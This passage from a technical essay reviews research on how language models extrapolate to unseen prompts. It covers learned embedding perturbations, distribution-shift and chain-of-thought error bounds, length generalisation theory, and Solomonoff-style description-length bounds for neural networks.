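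Mauve compares one model's texts with human texts, not with another model's predictions, so it doesn't measure extrapolation uncertainty. If one model answers two questions with "Sweden" and then "Norway", and another answers them with "Norway" and then "Sweden", the models disagree on both questions. But their collections of answers are identical, so a score that compares only the collections is the same for both. A direct test would train several models with and without perturbation and compare their next-token distributions after the same unseen prefixes.

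### Learned perturbations

Inserting random words is a crude way to produce a similar prompt. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the perturbation instead. A small neural network takes the prompt and a short vector of random numbers, and outputs a shift for every token's embedding. The base model then predicts from the shifted embeddings. Training adjusts the base model and the small network together.

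The perturbed model's probability for a token is an average over infinitely many shifts, which is impractical to compute exactly. To avoid computing it, Cen, Gu and colleagues pair each real next token with an artificial one, drawn from the model using an independent shift. The objective adds the log-probability of the real token and subtracts that of the artificial one, both under the same shift. If the model is correct, the two tokens have the same distribution, so their contributions to the gradient cancel on average. This "debiasing" addresses the mismatch between the earlier objective and the likelihood, which led to 0.68 instead of 1 in the example with A and B.

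Their theorems concern the estimated parameters and don't extend Theorems 1 to 4. The estimates approach a set of "true" parameters as the number $n$ of training sequences grows. Under stronger assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a term for stopping the training early. Cen, Gu and colleagues define the true parameters as all those at which the expected gradient is zero, so the set may also contain parameters that predict badly. None of these results limits how far two models can disagree after an unseen prefix.

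Theorem 3 would probably not help here either. In the experiments on real text, 64 random numbers determine the shift. If each token has 768 embedding coordinates, as in OPT-125M, a 20-token prompt has 15,360. The shifted versions of one prompt then form a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a 15,360-dimensional space, and two such surfaces generally don't meet. When they don't, the total variation distance between the two distributions of shifted prompts is 1, and the bound is useless.

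Cen, Gu and colleagues again trained on WikiText-2 but also tested on computer code and German text. The table gives perplexities (lower is better). "Random words" is the earlier method of Cen, Zhu and colleagues, and NEFTune adds random noise to the embeddings without learning it.

| Model and text | No perturbation | Random words | NEFTune | Learned, with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, code | 602 | 751 | 464 | 289 |
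| Qwen3, code | 40 | 43 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-Neo, code | 55 | 68 | 26 | 28 |
| OPT, German | 604 | 602 | 491 | 235 |
| Qwen3, German | 174 | 206 | 127 | 117 |
| GPT-Neo, German | 189 | 196 | 131 | 127 |

Learned perturbations beat training without perturbation in every row and beat NEFTune in all but one. Debiasing made almost no difference. Without it, the perplexities in these rows are unchanged for Qwen3 and GPT-Neo, and are 293 and 242 for OPT.

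The earlier method did worse here than expected from the first paper. In five of the six rows, random words gave a higher perplexity than no perturbation. On WebText, they raised OPT's Mauve score only from 0.33 to 0.34 and lowered GPT-Neo's from 0.47 to 0.45. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain this, since the two papers share three authors. But Cen, Gu and colleagues trained only on altered text, without the original copy, and used shorter inputs and a lower intensity than the first paper. The method's gain is fragile if changes like these are enough to remove it.

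The comparison with learned perturbations is seriously confounded by differences in training. Cen, Gu and colleagues froze the base model for their own method and trained only small added matrices (LoRA). For the other methods, they trained all the weights, at learning rates 40 to 100 times higher. A model that changes little in training keeps most of its existing ability to predict code and German. The choice of base model also matters a lot. After ordinary fine-tuning, perplexity on code was 40 for Qwen3 and 602 for OPT. With OPT, the learned method also had a lower perplexity on WikiText-2 itself, 129 against 145, so full fine-tuning may have overfitted the small corpus. Running LoRA at the same low learning rates without perturbation would show how much of the gain is due to the perturbation.

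The results for WikiText-103, intended as another test set, are identical to those for WikiText-2 in every row, so the two columns probably come from the same texts. On German text, perturbing only in training fell short of the full method by less than perturbing only in use did. In the first paper, perturbing GPT-2 only in training brought no significant gain on WebText.

The German samples also show that Mauve is a poor measure of whether text makes sense. GPT-Neo with learned perturbations scored 0.96 to 0.97 on German text. But its published continuation of an encyclopedia entry about the ASCII character code starts plausibly, then continues with "6 Continent Code Auctiec c for shorthand description" and the name of a Dutch town.

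## What can be proved when unseen prompts are built from familiar parts?

Most theorems about learning concern fresh samples from the distribution that produced the training data. These generalisation bounds cover ordinary unseen prefixes, but only on average and only for text from the same source. Extending them to prompts from other sources requires a further assumption that links those prompts to the training data, for example that they combine familiar steps or follow the same rule at a greater length.

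### Fresh text from the same source

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, proved such a bound for a simplified model of text. Each document has a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", and the probability that token $w$ comes next is proportional to

$$\exp\big(g(\text{last }r_1\text{ tokens})\cdot\phi_1(w)+h(\text{last }r_2\text{ tokens})\cdot\phi_2(w)\big).$$

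The function $g$ is the same in every document and represents short-range regularities. For example, "Yesterday, the weather was" is likely to continue with "nice" but not with "cat". The function $h$ represents the hidden context and changes from document to document, so "beer" becomes more likely when the context is a bar. The embeddings $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ turn each token into lists of $m_1$ and $m_2$ numbers, respectively.

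A transformer can learn $g$ from all $n$ training documents, but it has to infer $h$ from the $T$ tokens of the current document. For a vocabulary of $W$ tokens, Kong and colleagues showed that the expected KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the transformer's is at most of the order of

$$\frac Wn+n^{-a}+T^{-b}+W^{-c},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponents depend on how smooth $g$ and $h$ are, which the numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure. For $g$, $a=2\beta_1/(m_1r_1+2\beta_1)$. For $h$, $b=2\beta_2/((m_2-1)r_2+2\beta_2)$, while $c$ is $2\beta_2$ divided by $m_2-1$. With $\beta_2=1$, $m_2=3$ and $r_2=2$, the third term is $T^{-1/3}$, so a document eight times as long halves it. Smoothness does much of the work here. Without it, the transformer would have to learn separately what follows each pair of tokens in a given document, and a vocabulary of 50,000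 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs.

The theorem also requires the context embeddings to be spread almost evenly over a sphere, and training to find the exact minimum of the loss. More importantly for extrapolation, it assumes that the scores inside the exponential have a fixed limit, so every token has a probability of at least some constant divided by $W$ after every prefix. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that in real text, most tokens have a negligible probability at any given point. In their model, no prefix can be impossible in the way that "abaa" is in the toy language.

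### When the mix of prompts changes

Let $P$ be the distribution of training prompts and $Q$ the distribution of prompts in use, with average losses $R_P$ and $R_Q$. If the loss $\ell(s)$ at each prompt $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and each prompt has the same correct answer as before, then

$$R_Q\le R_P+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_Q\le R_P\cdot\max_s\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}.$$

The total variation distance here compares two distributions of prompts, not two next-token distributions. The change in average loss is the sum of $(Q(s)-P(s))\,\ell(s)$ over all prompts. This sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever $Q$ exceeds $P$ and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation distance, which proves the first inequality. The second inequality holds because $Q(s)$ is never more than the largest ratio times $P(s)$.

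For example, a model might answer 1% of its training prompts wrongly, and 5% of its training prompts might be legal questions. If a law firm then uses the model only for legal questions of the same kind, each question is 20 times as probable as in training, so the error rate is at most $0.01\times20=0.2$. The first inequality gives a weaker limit of 0.96, because the total variation distance is 0.95. The limit of 0.2 can't be improved without more information, since all of the model's errors may have been on legal questions.

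The ratio is infinite if any prompt in use has probability zero under the training distribution. If 3% of the prompts are like this and the rest come from the training distribution, the first inequality still gives a limit of 0.04, but only by counting every new prompt as an error. If all the prompts in use lie outside the support of $P$, neither inequality gives any information.

Long prompts are a problem even when the support stays the same, because small differences in token probability multiply. If each token of a 1,000-token prompt is 1.1 times as probable in use as in training, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$, times as probable. Both inequalities treat a prompt as a single object rather than as a combination of parts.

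### Chains of familiar steps

A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by writing out the French first. Writing intermediate steps before the answer is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) proved a bound for this kind of composition in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*.

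In their set-up, a chain has $T$ steps. At each step, the model reads a state, which is a fixed number of recent tokens, and writes $k$ new tokens, always choosing the most probable one. The new tokens join the end of the state and the oldest $k$ tokens drop out. Let $R_i$ be the average loss per token in step $i$ when everything before each token is correct. The loss on the final answer then satisfies

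$$R_{\text{final}}\le\frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss per token. Liang and colleagues keep $B$ finite by treating any probability below a small threshold as equal to that threshold. A threshold of 0.01 makes $B$ about 4.6 nats.

When the model makes its first mistake, the wrong token it chooses is at least as probable as the right one, so the right token has probability at most one half and loss at least $\ln 2$. The average loss over the step's $k$ tokens is then at least $(\ln 2)/k$. The probability that the first mistake falls in step $i$ is therefore at most $kR_i/\ln 2$.

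Until that mistake, the model's text is identical to the correct chain, so losses measured on correct chains apply to it exactly. After it, the model conditions on its own mistake, and the proof assigns the final answer the maximum loss, $B$. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how the model continues after a mistake, but it assigns the maximum loss even if the model corrects the mistake.

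For ten steps of 20 tokens each, with a loss of 0.0001 nats per token, the probability of any mistake is at most 0.029 and the final loss is at most 0.13 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, where the right token typically has a probability of 99%, the bound on the final loss rises to 13 nats, which is useless because that loss can't exceed 4.6 nats.

If the loss per step stays the same, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Liang and colleagues constructed a task where the actual error also grows this way. Each step introduces a mistake with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and every mistake persists to the end. The final answer after $T$ steps is then wrong with probability $1-(1-p)^T$. For $p=0.001$, this is 1% after ten steps and 9.5% after a hundred.

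We also have to estimate the true losses $R_i$ from data. With $n$ training examples of each step, the gap between the summed true losses and the summed training losses grows as $\sqrt{T/n}$, because one model learns from all the steps together. If the total number of examples is fixed instead, the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$.

This part of the theory gives no usable figure for current models, because the gap also grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. For 4 billion parameters and a million examples per step, the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples is about 63, before any other factors.

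### Does each step really look familiar?

Liang and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one correct continuation, word for word. A step that could be phrased in more than one way violates this assumption. The state must also contain all the information needed for the next step. In their experiments, accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68% when the written steps left out the list of remaining operations.

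The most demanding assumption is that the training examples for each step follow the same distribution as the states in a correct chain. A state includes as much of the text of earlier steps as fits. If the state is long, a training example for the last step would contain nearly the whole chain, but the theorem is meant to cover cases where no complete chain appeared in training.

Training might instead show each step on its own. Liang and colleagues have a second version of the bound for such cases. For each step, it adds the largest difference, over all models in the class, between the loss on the training states and the loss on the states in use. They bound this difference by $2B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions of states, though $B$ times the distance is enough because their loss is never negative. If a step with its history never looks like the same step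 on its own, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless again.

The difference can still be zero if every model in the class ignores the history and the part of the state the models read has the same distribution as in training. In the earlier three-token example, every model ignored all but the last token. Familiar steps guarantee a correct chain only if something rules out models that respond to the unfamiliar text around those steps. A general-purpose transformer can read its whole context, so its architecture doesn't rule out such models.

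### From short sequences to long ones

Every corpus has a longest sequence, so any longer prompt is outside its support. Theorists usually study an ideal case where the learner sees the correct output for every possible sequence up to some length $N$ and fits them all perfectly. They ask whether two transformers that agree on all these sequences must also agree on longer ones. This is a question about extrapolation uncertainty in which the training support is every sequence up to length $N$. The prompt "abaa" would no longer be unseen, because training would include every four-letter string.

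*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised learner. From the transformers that can read up to $n$ tokens and are correct on every input up to length $n/2$, the learner selects one that almost minimises a complexity penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also applies to attention based purely on the distance between far-apart positions.

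For some tasks, a single algorithm of limited complexity works at every length and uses a token's position only in restricted ways, such as looking a fixed number of tokens back. Huang and colleagues proved that, for these tasks, the learner chooses an algorithm that is correct up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough. The penalty leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate fails at some length, so after the last of these lengths only correct algorithms remain.

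To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier positions with some property and compare the counts. Any task with a C-RASP program has the guarantee, including deciding which of two letters is in the majority, checking whether parentheses balance, and recognising $a^nb^nc^n$, a relative of the toy language. Copying a string also qualifies if no symbol occurs twice, because the model can find the current symbol in the original and write the symbol that followed it.

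Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers don't qualify. In the allowed kind of algorithm, the second half of a text of length $2N$ can depend on the first half only through about $C\log N$ bits of information, for some constant $C$. Copying a random string of $N$ binary digits requires $N$ bits, which exceeds this limit when the string is long. Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of a's is even, has no C-RASP program either. The theorem doesn't prove that transformers fail on these tasks, but C-RASP predicted success and failure well in Huang and colleagues' experiments. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension that covers growing vocabularies as well as lengths.

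### How long must the training sequences be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem gives no figure for "large enough". Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first such figures, for transformers with one or two layers. They replace each long sequence with a short one on which each of the two transformers being compared behaves almost as it does on the long one. For instance, if a model's output depends only on the proportions of 0s and 1s, it is the same for 6,000 zeros and 4,000 ones as for six zeros and four ones. Two such models that agree on the short string must therefore agree on the long one.

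For one layer and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, a sufficient training length is of the order of

$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{L^2\Delta^7\,W^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between different attention scores, and $L$ a measure of the size of the weights. The transformer's position signals repeat every $\Delta$ tokens, and exact distances matter only within the last $\tau$ tokens. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the second term four times as large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contributes a factor of about $10^{28}$, so the formula is informative only for very small vocabularies.

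With two layers, the sufficient length can grow exponentially with the weights of the first layer. Consider the task of finding earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens and predicting what followed them. Izzo and colleagues argue heuristically that a length of about $(1/\varepsilon)^{ck^2}$ suffices for accuracy to within $\varepsilon$, where $c$ is some constant. If $c$ were 1 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, this length would be ten tokens for $k=1$ and a billion for $k=3$.

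Real training achieves a low average loss, not a low loss on every sequence. Izzo and colleagues extended their one-layer result to average errors, but only for random sequences whose token frequencies don't change with length. They explain that some condition of this kind is unavoidable because, if short texts used one set of tokens and long texts another, no amount of training on short texts would prepare a model for long ones, and the switch could come at any length.

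Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general formula of this kind exists for C-RASP, even for programs with only two layers of counting. For any limit on program size, some finite training length distinguishes all the different programs, but no algorithm can calculate a length guaranteed to be enough.

The proof translates any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution, so the program rejects every string if the equation has no solution. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length, a computer could run the program on every string up to that length, and if the program accepted none of them, the equation would have no solution. This procedure would determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved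 that no algorithm can do this when he settled Hilbert's tenth problem.

The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers if they don't round numbers inside the attention calculation. It doesn't contradict Izzo and colleagues' result, because their two-layer transformers can't make the abrupt decisions that C-RASP programs seem to need. It also concerns the worst programs of each size, and majority is much easier to identify. Strings whose length is quadratic in the largest constant are enough to identify it among one-layer programs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalisation so far, but finds that the lack of a computable bound leads to paradoxes.

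For transformers that round every number, Yang and colleagues did find a computable bound on the training length needed. The bound is exponential in the size of the transformer, and in the worst case no shorter length works. For example, a transformer with $p$ bits of precision can check whether a string has at least $2^p$ a's. On strings with fewer than $2^p$ letters, it gives the same answer as a transformer that always answers no. With 16 bits, the two first differ at 65,536 letters.

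### More examples or longer ones?

A learner cannot realistically see every string up to a given length, since there are about $10^{30}$ binary strings of length 100. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead assume that the learner sees $N$ random strings of length up to $K$. Their main learner draws random weights until a transformer fits all the training strings. This favours functions that many weight settings produce, and is a rough stand-in for the inductive bias of real training.

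One result covers transformers that round every number and have no position signals. Such a transformer can record that something has occurred, but can't erase the record. If it looks for an a, then a later b, then another a, it never returns to an earlier stage. The comparison between two such transformers works the same way, so the number of stages has some maximum, $C$. If the two transformers agree on all strings of up to $C$ letters, they agree on every string.

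With an alphabet of $s$ letters, each random letter has a chance of at least $1/s$ of moving the comparison forward until it reaches a final stage. Let $a_C(K)$ be the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. With high probability, the error rate on strings of length up to $M$, for any $M\ge K$, is then at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{A}{N\,a_C(K)},$$

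where $A$ depends on the size of the transformers and the confidence required. The table shows how much the training length matters for a two-letter alphabet and $C=20$.

| Longest training string, $K$ | $a_C(K)$ | Factor by which the number of strings grows |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | about 1,050,000 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of strings by a factor of almost 600,000. Making the strings longer than that has little further effect, because $a_C(K)$ can't exceed 1.

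Henry and colleagues warn that their constants are too large for realistic predictions. One of their two formulas for $C$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{rL+s}{s}$, where $L$ is now the number of layers and $r$ depends on the numerical precision. For 32 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is about $10^{115}$ even if $r$ is only 1. The other formula gives a larger value for 16-bit numbers and attention heads of 64 dimensions.

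### What each guarantee needs from the world

| Guarantee | Prompts in use | Correct predictions | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source (Kong and colleagues) | Follow the training distribution | Change smoothly with the embeddings | Finds the exact minimum of the loss |
| Shift inequalities | Overlap heavily with the training distribution | Are the same for each prompt as in training | Has a low average loss |
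| Chains (Liang and colleagues) | Present each step as training did | Have one wording, which the current state determines | Has a very low loss on every step |
| Longer sequences (Huang and colleagues, and later work) | Differ from the training sequences in length | Follow one limited algorithm at all lengths | Fits perfectly, and favours simple or common solutions |

Developers can partly check the assumptions about prompts, for instance by comparing the prompts they receive with the corpus. The assumptions about correct predictions are harder to check because they concern cases that the training data doesn't contain. For example, the true rule might change at some point, like "quus", and report the majority letter in strings of up to a million letters but the minority letter in longer ones. Yang and colleagues measure a program's size with its constants written in binary, so the number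 a million adds only 20 digits, and the switch itself needs just a few more symbols. Assuming that the true rule has a short program therefore doesn't rule out such a switch, and only training strings longer than a million letters would reveal it.

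## Does a preference for simple explanations limit the errors?

The switching rule reports the majority letter for strings of up to a million letters and the minority letter for longer ones. It fits the shorter strings as well as plain majority does, but its program is longer. Suppose the program needs 30 extra bits, and a learner halves a program's weight for every extra bit. Plain majority then gets about a billion times as much weight. If the switching rule is true and we ignore all other rules, the learner gives the right answer on the first longer string a probability of about one in a billion, which is a loss of 30 bits. That answer rules out plain majority, so the learner gets the later strings right. The preference for short programs therefore limits the total loss to about 30 bits, though it doesn't prevent the error.

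### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed applying this preference to all possible programs in 1964. In Solomonoff induction, each program $\nu$, with a length of $\ell(\nu)$ bits, gives every sequence $x$ a probability $\nu(x)$. The learner adds these up, with more weight for shorter programs:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Its probability for the next symbol $a$ is $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$. Programs that gave the observed symbols a low probability lose influence, as Bayes' rule requires.

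No computer can calculate the full sum, but a sum over a small set of programs is easy to calculate. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) lists 177,591 programs that write sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. The program "repeat 01" takes 6.17 bits and gets 1.7% of the total weight. A program that works out each symbol from the previous two takes 20.43 bits and gets less than a millionth of the weight.

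The limit on the errors follows in two lines. The sum includes the true program $\mu$, and no term is negative, so

$$\xi(x)\ge 2^{-\ell(\mu)}\mu(x),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\ell(\mu).$$

The learner's successive predictions multiply to $\xi(x)$, so the left side of the second inequality is its total excess loss compared with a predictor given the true program from the start. This excess is at most the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, however long the sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) extends this argument from single sequences to whole training sets. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's 1978 version, which limits the total squared error.

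If the true program is deterministic and has weight $w$, the probabilities the learner gives to wrong symbols add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011). In the small set of programs, this bound is about 4 for "repeat 01" and 14 for the two-symbol rule.

Program lengths depend on the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the language changes the bound only by a constant, but Young warns that a bad enough choice of language makes the bound arbitrarily large.

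### The same argument for neural networks

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) replaces programs with the parameter settings of a neural network. The learner starts with equal weight on every setting in a large box. It predicts each label $y_n$ for an input $x_n$ by averaging the predictions of all the networks, according to their weights, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule after receiving the correct label. The labels are yes or no, but the proof also works if $x_n$ is a prefix and $y_n$ the next token.

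Write $p_n$ for the true distribution of the $n$-th label, $P_n$ for the learner's prediction and $f^*_n$ for the prediction of a reference network with parameters $w^*$. The expected loss in bits of a prediction $q$ is the cross-entropy $H(p,q)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)$. For any number of predictions $N$, any reference network and any tolerance $\varepsilon\ge0$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^N H(p_n,P_n)\;\le\; C+N\varepsilon+\sum_{n=1}^N H(p_n,f^*_n).$$

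The last term is the reference network's own loss on the same inputs. If no network of this architecture predicts well after a shift, this term is large and the bound doesn't help. The description length $C$ takes the place of program length:

$$C=-\log_2\frac{\text{volume of settings } w \text{ with } |\log_2 f_w(y\mid x)-\log_2 f_{w^*}(y\mid x)|\le\varepsilon\text{ for all }x,y}{\text{volume of the whole box}}.$$

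If one part in 1,024 of the box behaves like the reference network, $C$ is 10 bits. The tolerance is necessary because parameters are real numbers, and the settings that match the reference exactly may have zero volume. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces $N\varepsilon$ but increases $C$.

The proof resembles Solomonoff's. The probability that the learner gives to a whole list of labels is the average of the probabilities given by the networks in the box. Networks that match the reference make up a share $2^{-C}$ of the box, and each gives the list at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the reference's probability. Counting the other networks' probabilities as zero can only lower the average, so the learner's total loss is at most $C+N\varepsilon$ bits above the reference's.

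This inequality holds for every list of inputs and labels, so the inputs need not come from any particular distribution. An opponent could even choose each prompt after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. The bounds in the last section relied on the training distribution to determine which inputs matter. Here the definition of $C$ requires networks to match the reference on every input, so no choice of prompts can make the matching networks differ from it. Bushnaq points out that leaving inputs that will certainly never occur out of the definition may reduce $C$.

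Extrapolation uncertainty depends on the two models that fit the data but disagree most, even if they occupy very little of the parameter space. By contrast, a rare network that predicts badly has little effect on Bushnaq's bound, because the learner gives it so little weight.

### A thousand bits

Suppose $C$ is 1,000 bits and we ignore the tolerance term. Over a million predictions, the learner's average excess loss is at most 0.001 bits. (The tolerance is not always negligible. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, it would add another 1,000 bits over the million predictions.)

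But the bound allows the whole excess to fall on the first prompts after a shift. The learner could give the right answer a probability 1,024 times lower than the reference does on each of the first 100 unfamiliar prompts, an excess of 10 bits per prompt, and then match the reference on the other 999,900. For a single prompt, the bound guarantees only that the excess is at most 1,000 bits, which is too loose to be useful.

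Training can use up part of this allowance. Suppose the training data raise the weight of the networks that match the reference from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-10}$. The remaining weight is on networks that fit the training data about equally well but may behave differently elsewhere. After training, the learner's total excess is at most 10 bits if it keeps updating.

A deployed language model usually has frozen weights. If the Bayesian average also stops updating at deployment, its excess is still at most 10 bits on any one prompt, but it can be that large on every prompt, so the limit over a million prompts rises from 10 bits to 10 million. In the majority example, a frozen learner would get every string longer than a million letters wrong.

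A model with frozen weights can still adapt within a prompt. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a model trained on sequences from many sources. The model with the lowest possible loss predicts like a Bayesian mixture of the sources, so it infers the current source from the text so far. Solomonoff's bound then applies within the sequence, but only if the correct continuations appear there, and the model starts over with each new conversation.

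A model that only approximates the mixture can lose this protection. Li and Teng take a beginning that has a tiny probability $q$ under the mixture but is certain to occur under one particular source. They replace the model's next $N$ predictions after that beginning with coin tosses, which raises the training loss by at most $qN$ bits. If $q=2^{-30}$ and the model may exceed the minimum loss by 0.001 bits per sequence, about a million of its predictions can be coin tosses. In the worst case, the extra error grows exponentially with the length of the source's program. But the extra squared error per sequence is at most 0.0007 when averaged over sources in their training proportions.

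Zenil and colleagues tested whether language models behave like such mixtures. A mixture that gives some simple predictor a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits behind it. The researchers compared 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to a rule that predicts each digit from its frequency so far. On their worst 24-digit sequences, all the models exceeded this limit, falling a median of 36.5 bits behind the rule. But the weight of 0.10 comes from the researchers' own reference mixture, and a language model might give the rule less weight. Whether the gap stops growing matters more. Over 256 digits, it levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for three others.

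### How large is C for a real model?

Nobody has measured $C$ for a large language model. The closest figure is for Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that randomly drawn starting weights would have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving like the trained model, to within an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. This corresponds to a description length of 1.2 billion bits.

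A total of 1.2 billion bits is less than 0.004 bits per token over the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. But it would also allow an excess of 10 bits on each of 120 million prompts, so a value this large doesn't usefully limit the error on the first prompts after a shift.

The true $C$ could be larger than this estimate, because Scherlis and Belrose measured average agreement on 20 passages of ordinary text, while $C$ requires agreement on every possible prefix, including gibberish, and for every token, however improbable. It could also be smaller, because they counted only settings around the trained weights and their method tends to underestimate the volume. The estimate comes to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits a computer needs to store one at full precision, so either the estimate is too high or the trained weights are far from typical starting values.

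For larger models, researchers have estimated the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) found in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters were harder to compress when their estimated coefficient was higher. This supports using volume as a measure of complexity, but the theory behind the coefficient assumes independent samples from one distribution.

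Bushnaq leaves open whether $C$ follows a similar law and whether the same sampling methods could estimate it. He expects $C$ to be smaller than the corresponding quantity for the training distribution, which seems to be a slip. If the reference network is perfect, every network that matches it on all inputs also matches it on average, so fewer settings qualify and $C$ can't be smaller.

### Is simplicity why networks generalise?

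The bound holds for any model with parameters, including one that generalizes badly. Suppose a model has a single parameter between 0 and 1. It adds if the parameter is above 0.999, and otherwise computes "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. For addition, $C$ is only about 10 bits. But after any amount of training on numbers below 57, the Bayesian average still assigns 99.9% probability to 5 as the answer to 68 plus 57. The bound is useful only if the rules we want occupy a large share of the architecture's parameter space.

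In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) made a similar objection to singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory includes a theorem that such learners eventually generalise well. Skalse called this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because the theorem guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model. His example was a polynomial model with redundant parameters, which he argued would favour a complicated curve over a simple one.

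Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, agreed in the comments that such models can exist. He added that the theory measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model, which may differ from program length. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise at all, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that this fairly stated his criticism.

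Skalse's explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing at random from the parameter settings that fit the data. He adds that this preference for simple functions helps only if real problems tend to have simple solutions, and that mathematics can't establish whether they do.

Some evidence supports both parts. Scherlis and Belrose cite two studies. Teney and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks compute very simple functions. Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted the data, and on very simple tasks the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on other images. By the end of training, it occupied a smaller volume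 than an ordinary classifier.

They nevertheless think real training probably doesn't sample exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The difference matters because the bound applies to an average over networks. If half the posterior weight is on networks that match the reference, the average's loss is at most 1 bit higher than the reference's. A single network drawn from the same posterior has a 50% chance of not matching, and in that case its loss has no upper limit. Gradient descent produces one network, and the bracket classifiers show that networks trained on the same kind of data can learn opposite rules.

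It is also unclear whether networks and programs favour the same explanations. Bushnaq conjectures that, given enough time and memory, a learner using programs would do almost as well as one using networks, because a program can simulate a network. He thinks the reverse is false in general, since a family of polynomials would count as a network under his definition. The reverse may hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because they can simulate a computer. He hasn't yet proved this, because parameters that the simulation doesn't use can interfere with it.

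Even among programs, favouring short ones doesn't always help. In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and tested them on the next 64. Averaging equally over all the listed programs that fitted the 16 bits predicted 74.8% of the later bits correctly. Giving shorter programs more weight reduced this to 65.4%, and a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits predicted 54.4%. The researchers had chosen ambiguous sequences, which may have disadvantaged the preference for short programs. The list also always contained the true program, which probably helped more than any choice of weights.

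## What do models trained on known data do outside it?

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out large errors on the first unfamiliar prompts, so researchers have to measure how trained models behave on such prompts. Outsiders can rarely be sure that a prompt is new to a commercial chatbot. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model from scratch on generated data, but the data are usually letter puzzles or invented facts rather than ordinary text.

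### Keeping one rule when a prompt breaks another

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues extended the "abaa" experiment to six artificial languages and five architectures. Every training string obeys two rules. Each test prompt breaks one of them in a way no continuation can fix, and the researchers check whether the completed string still obeys the other.

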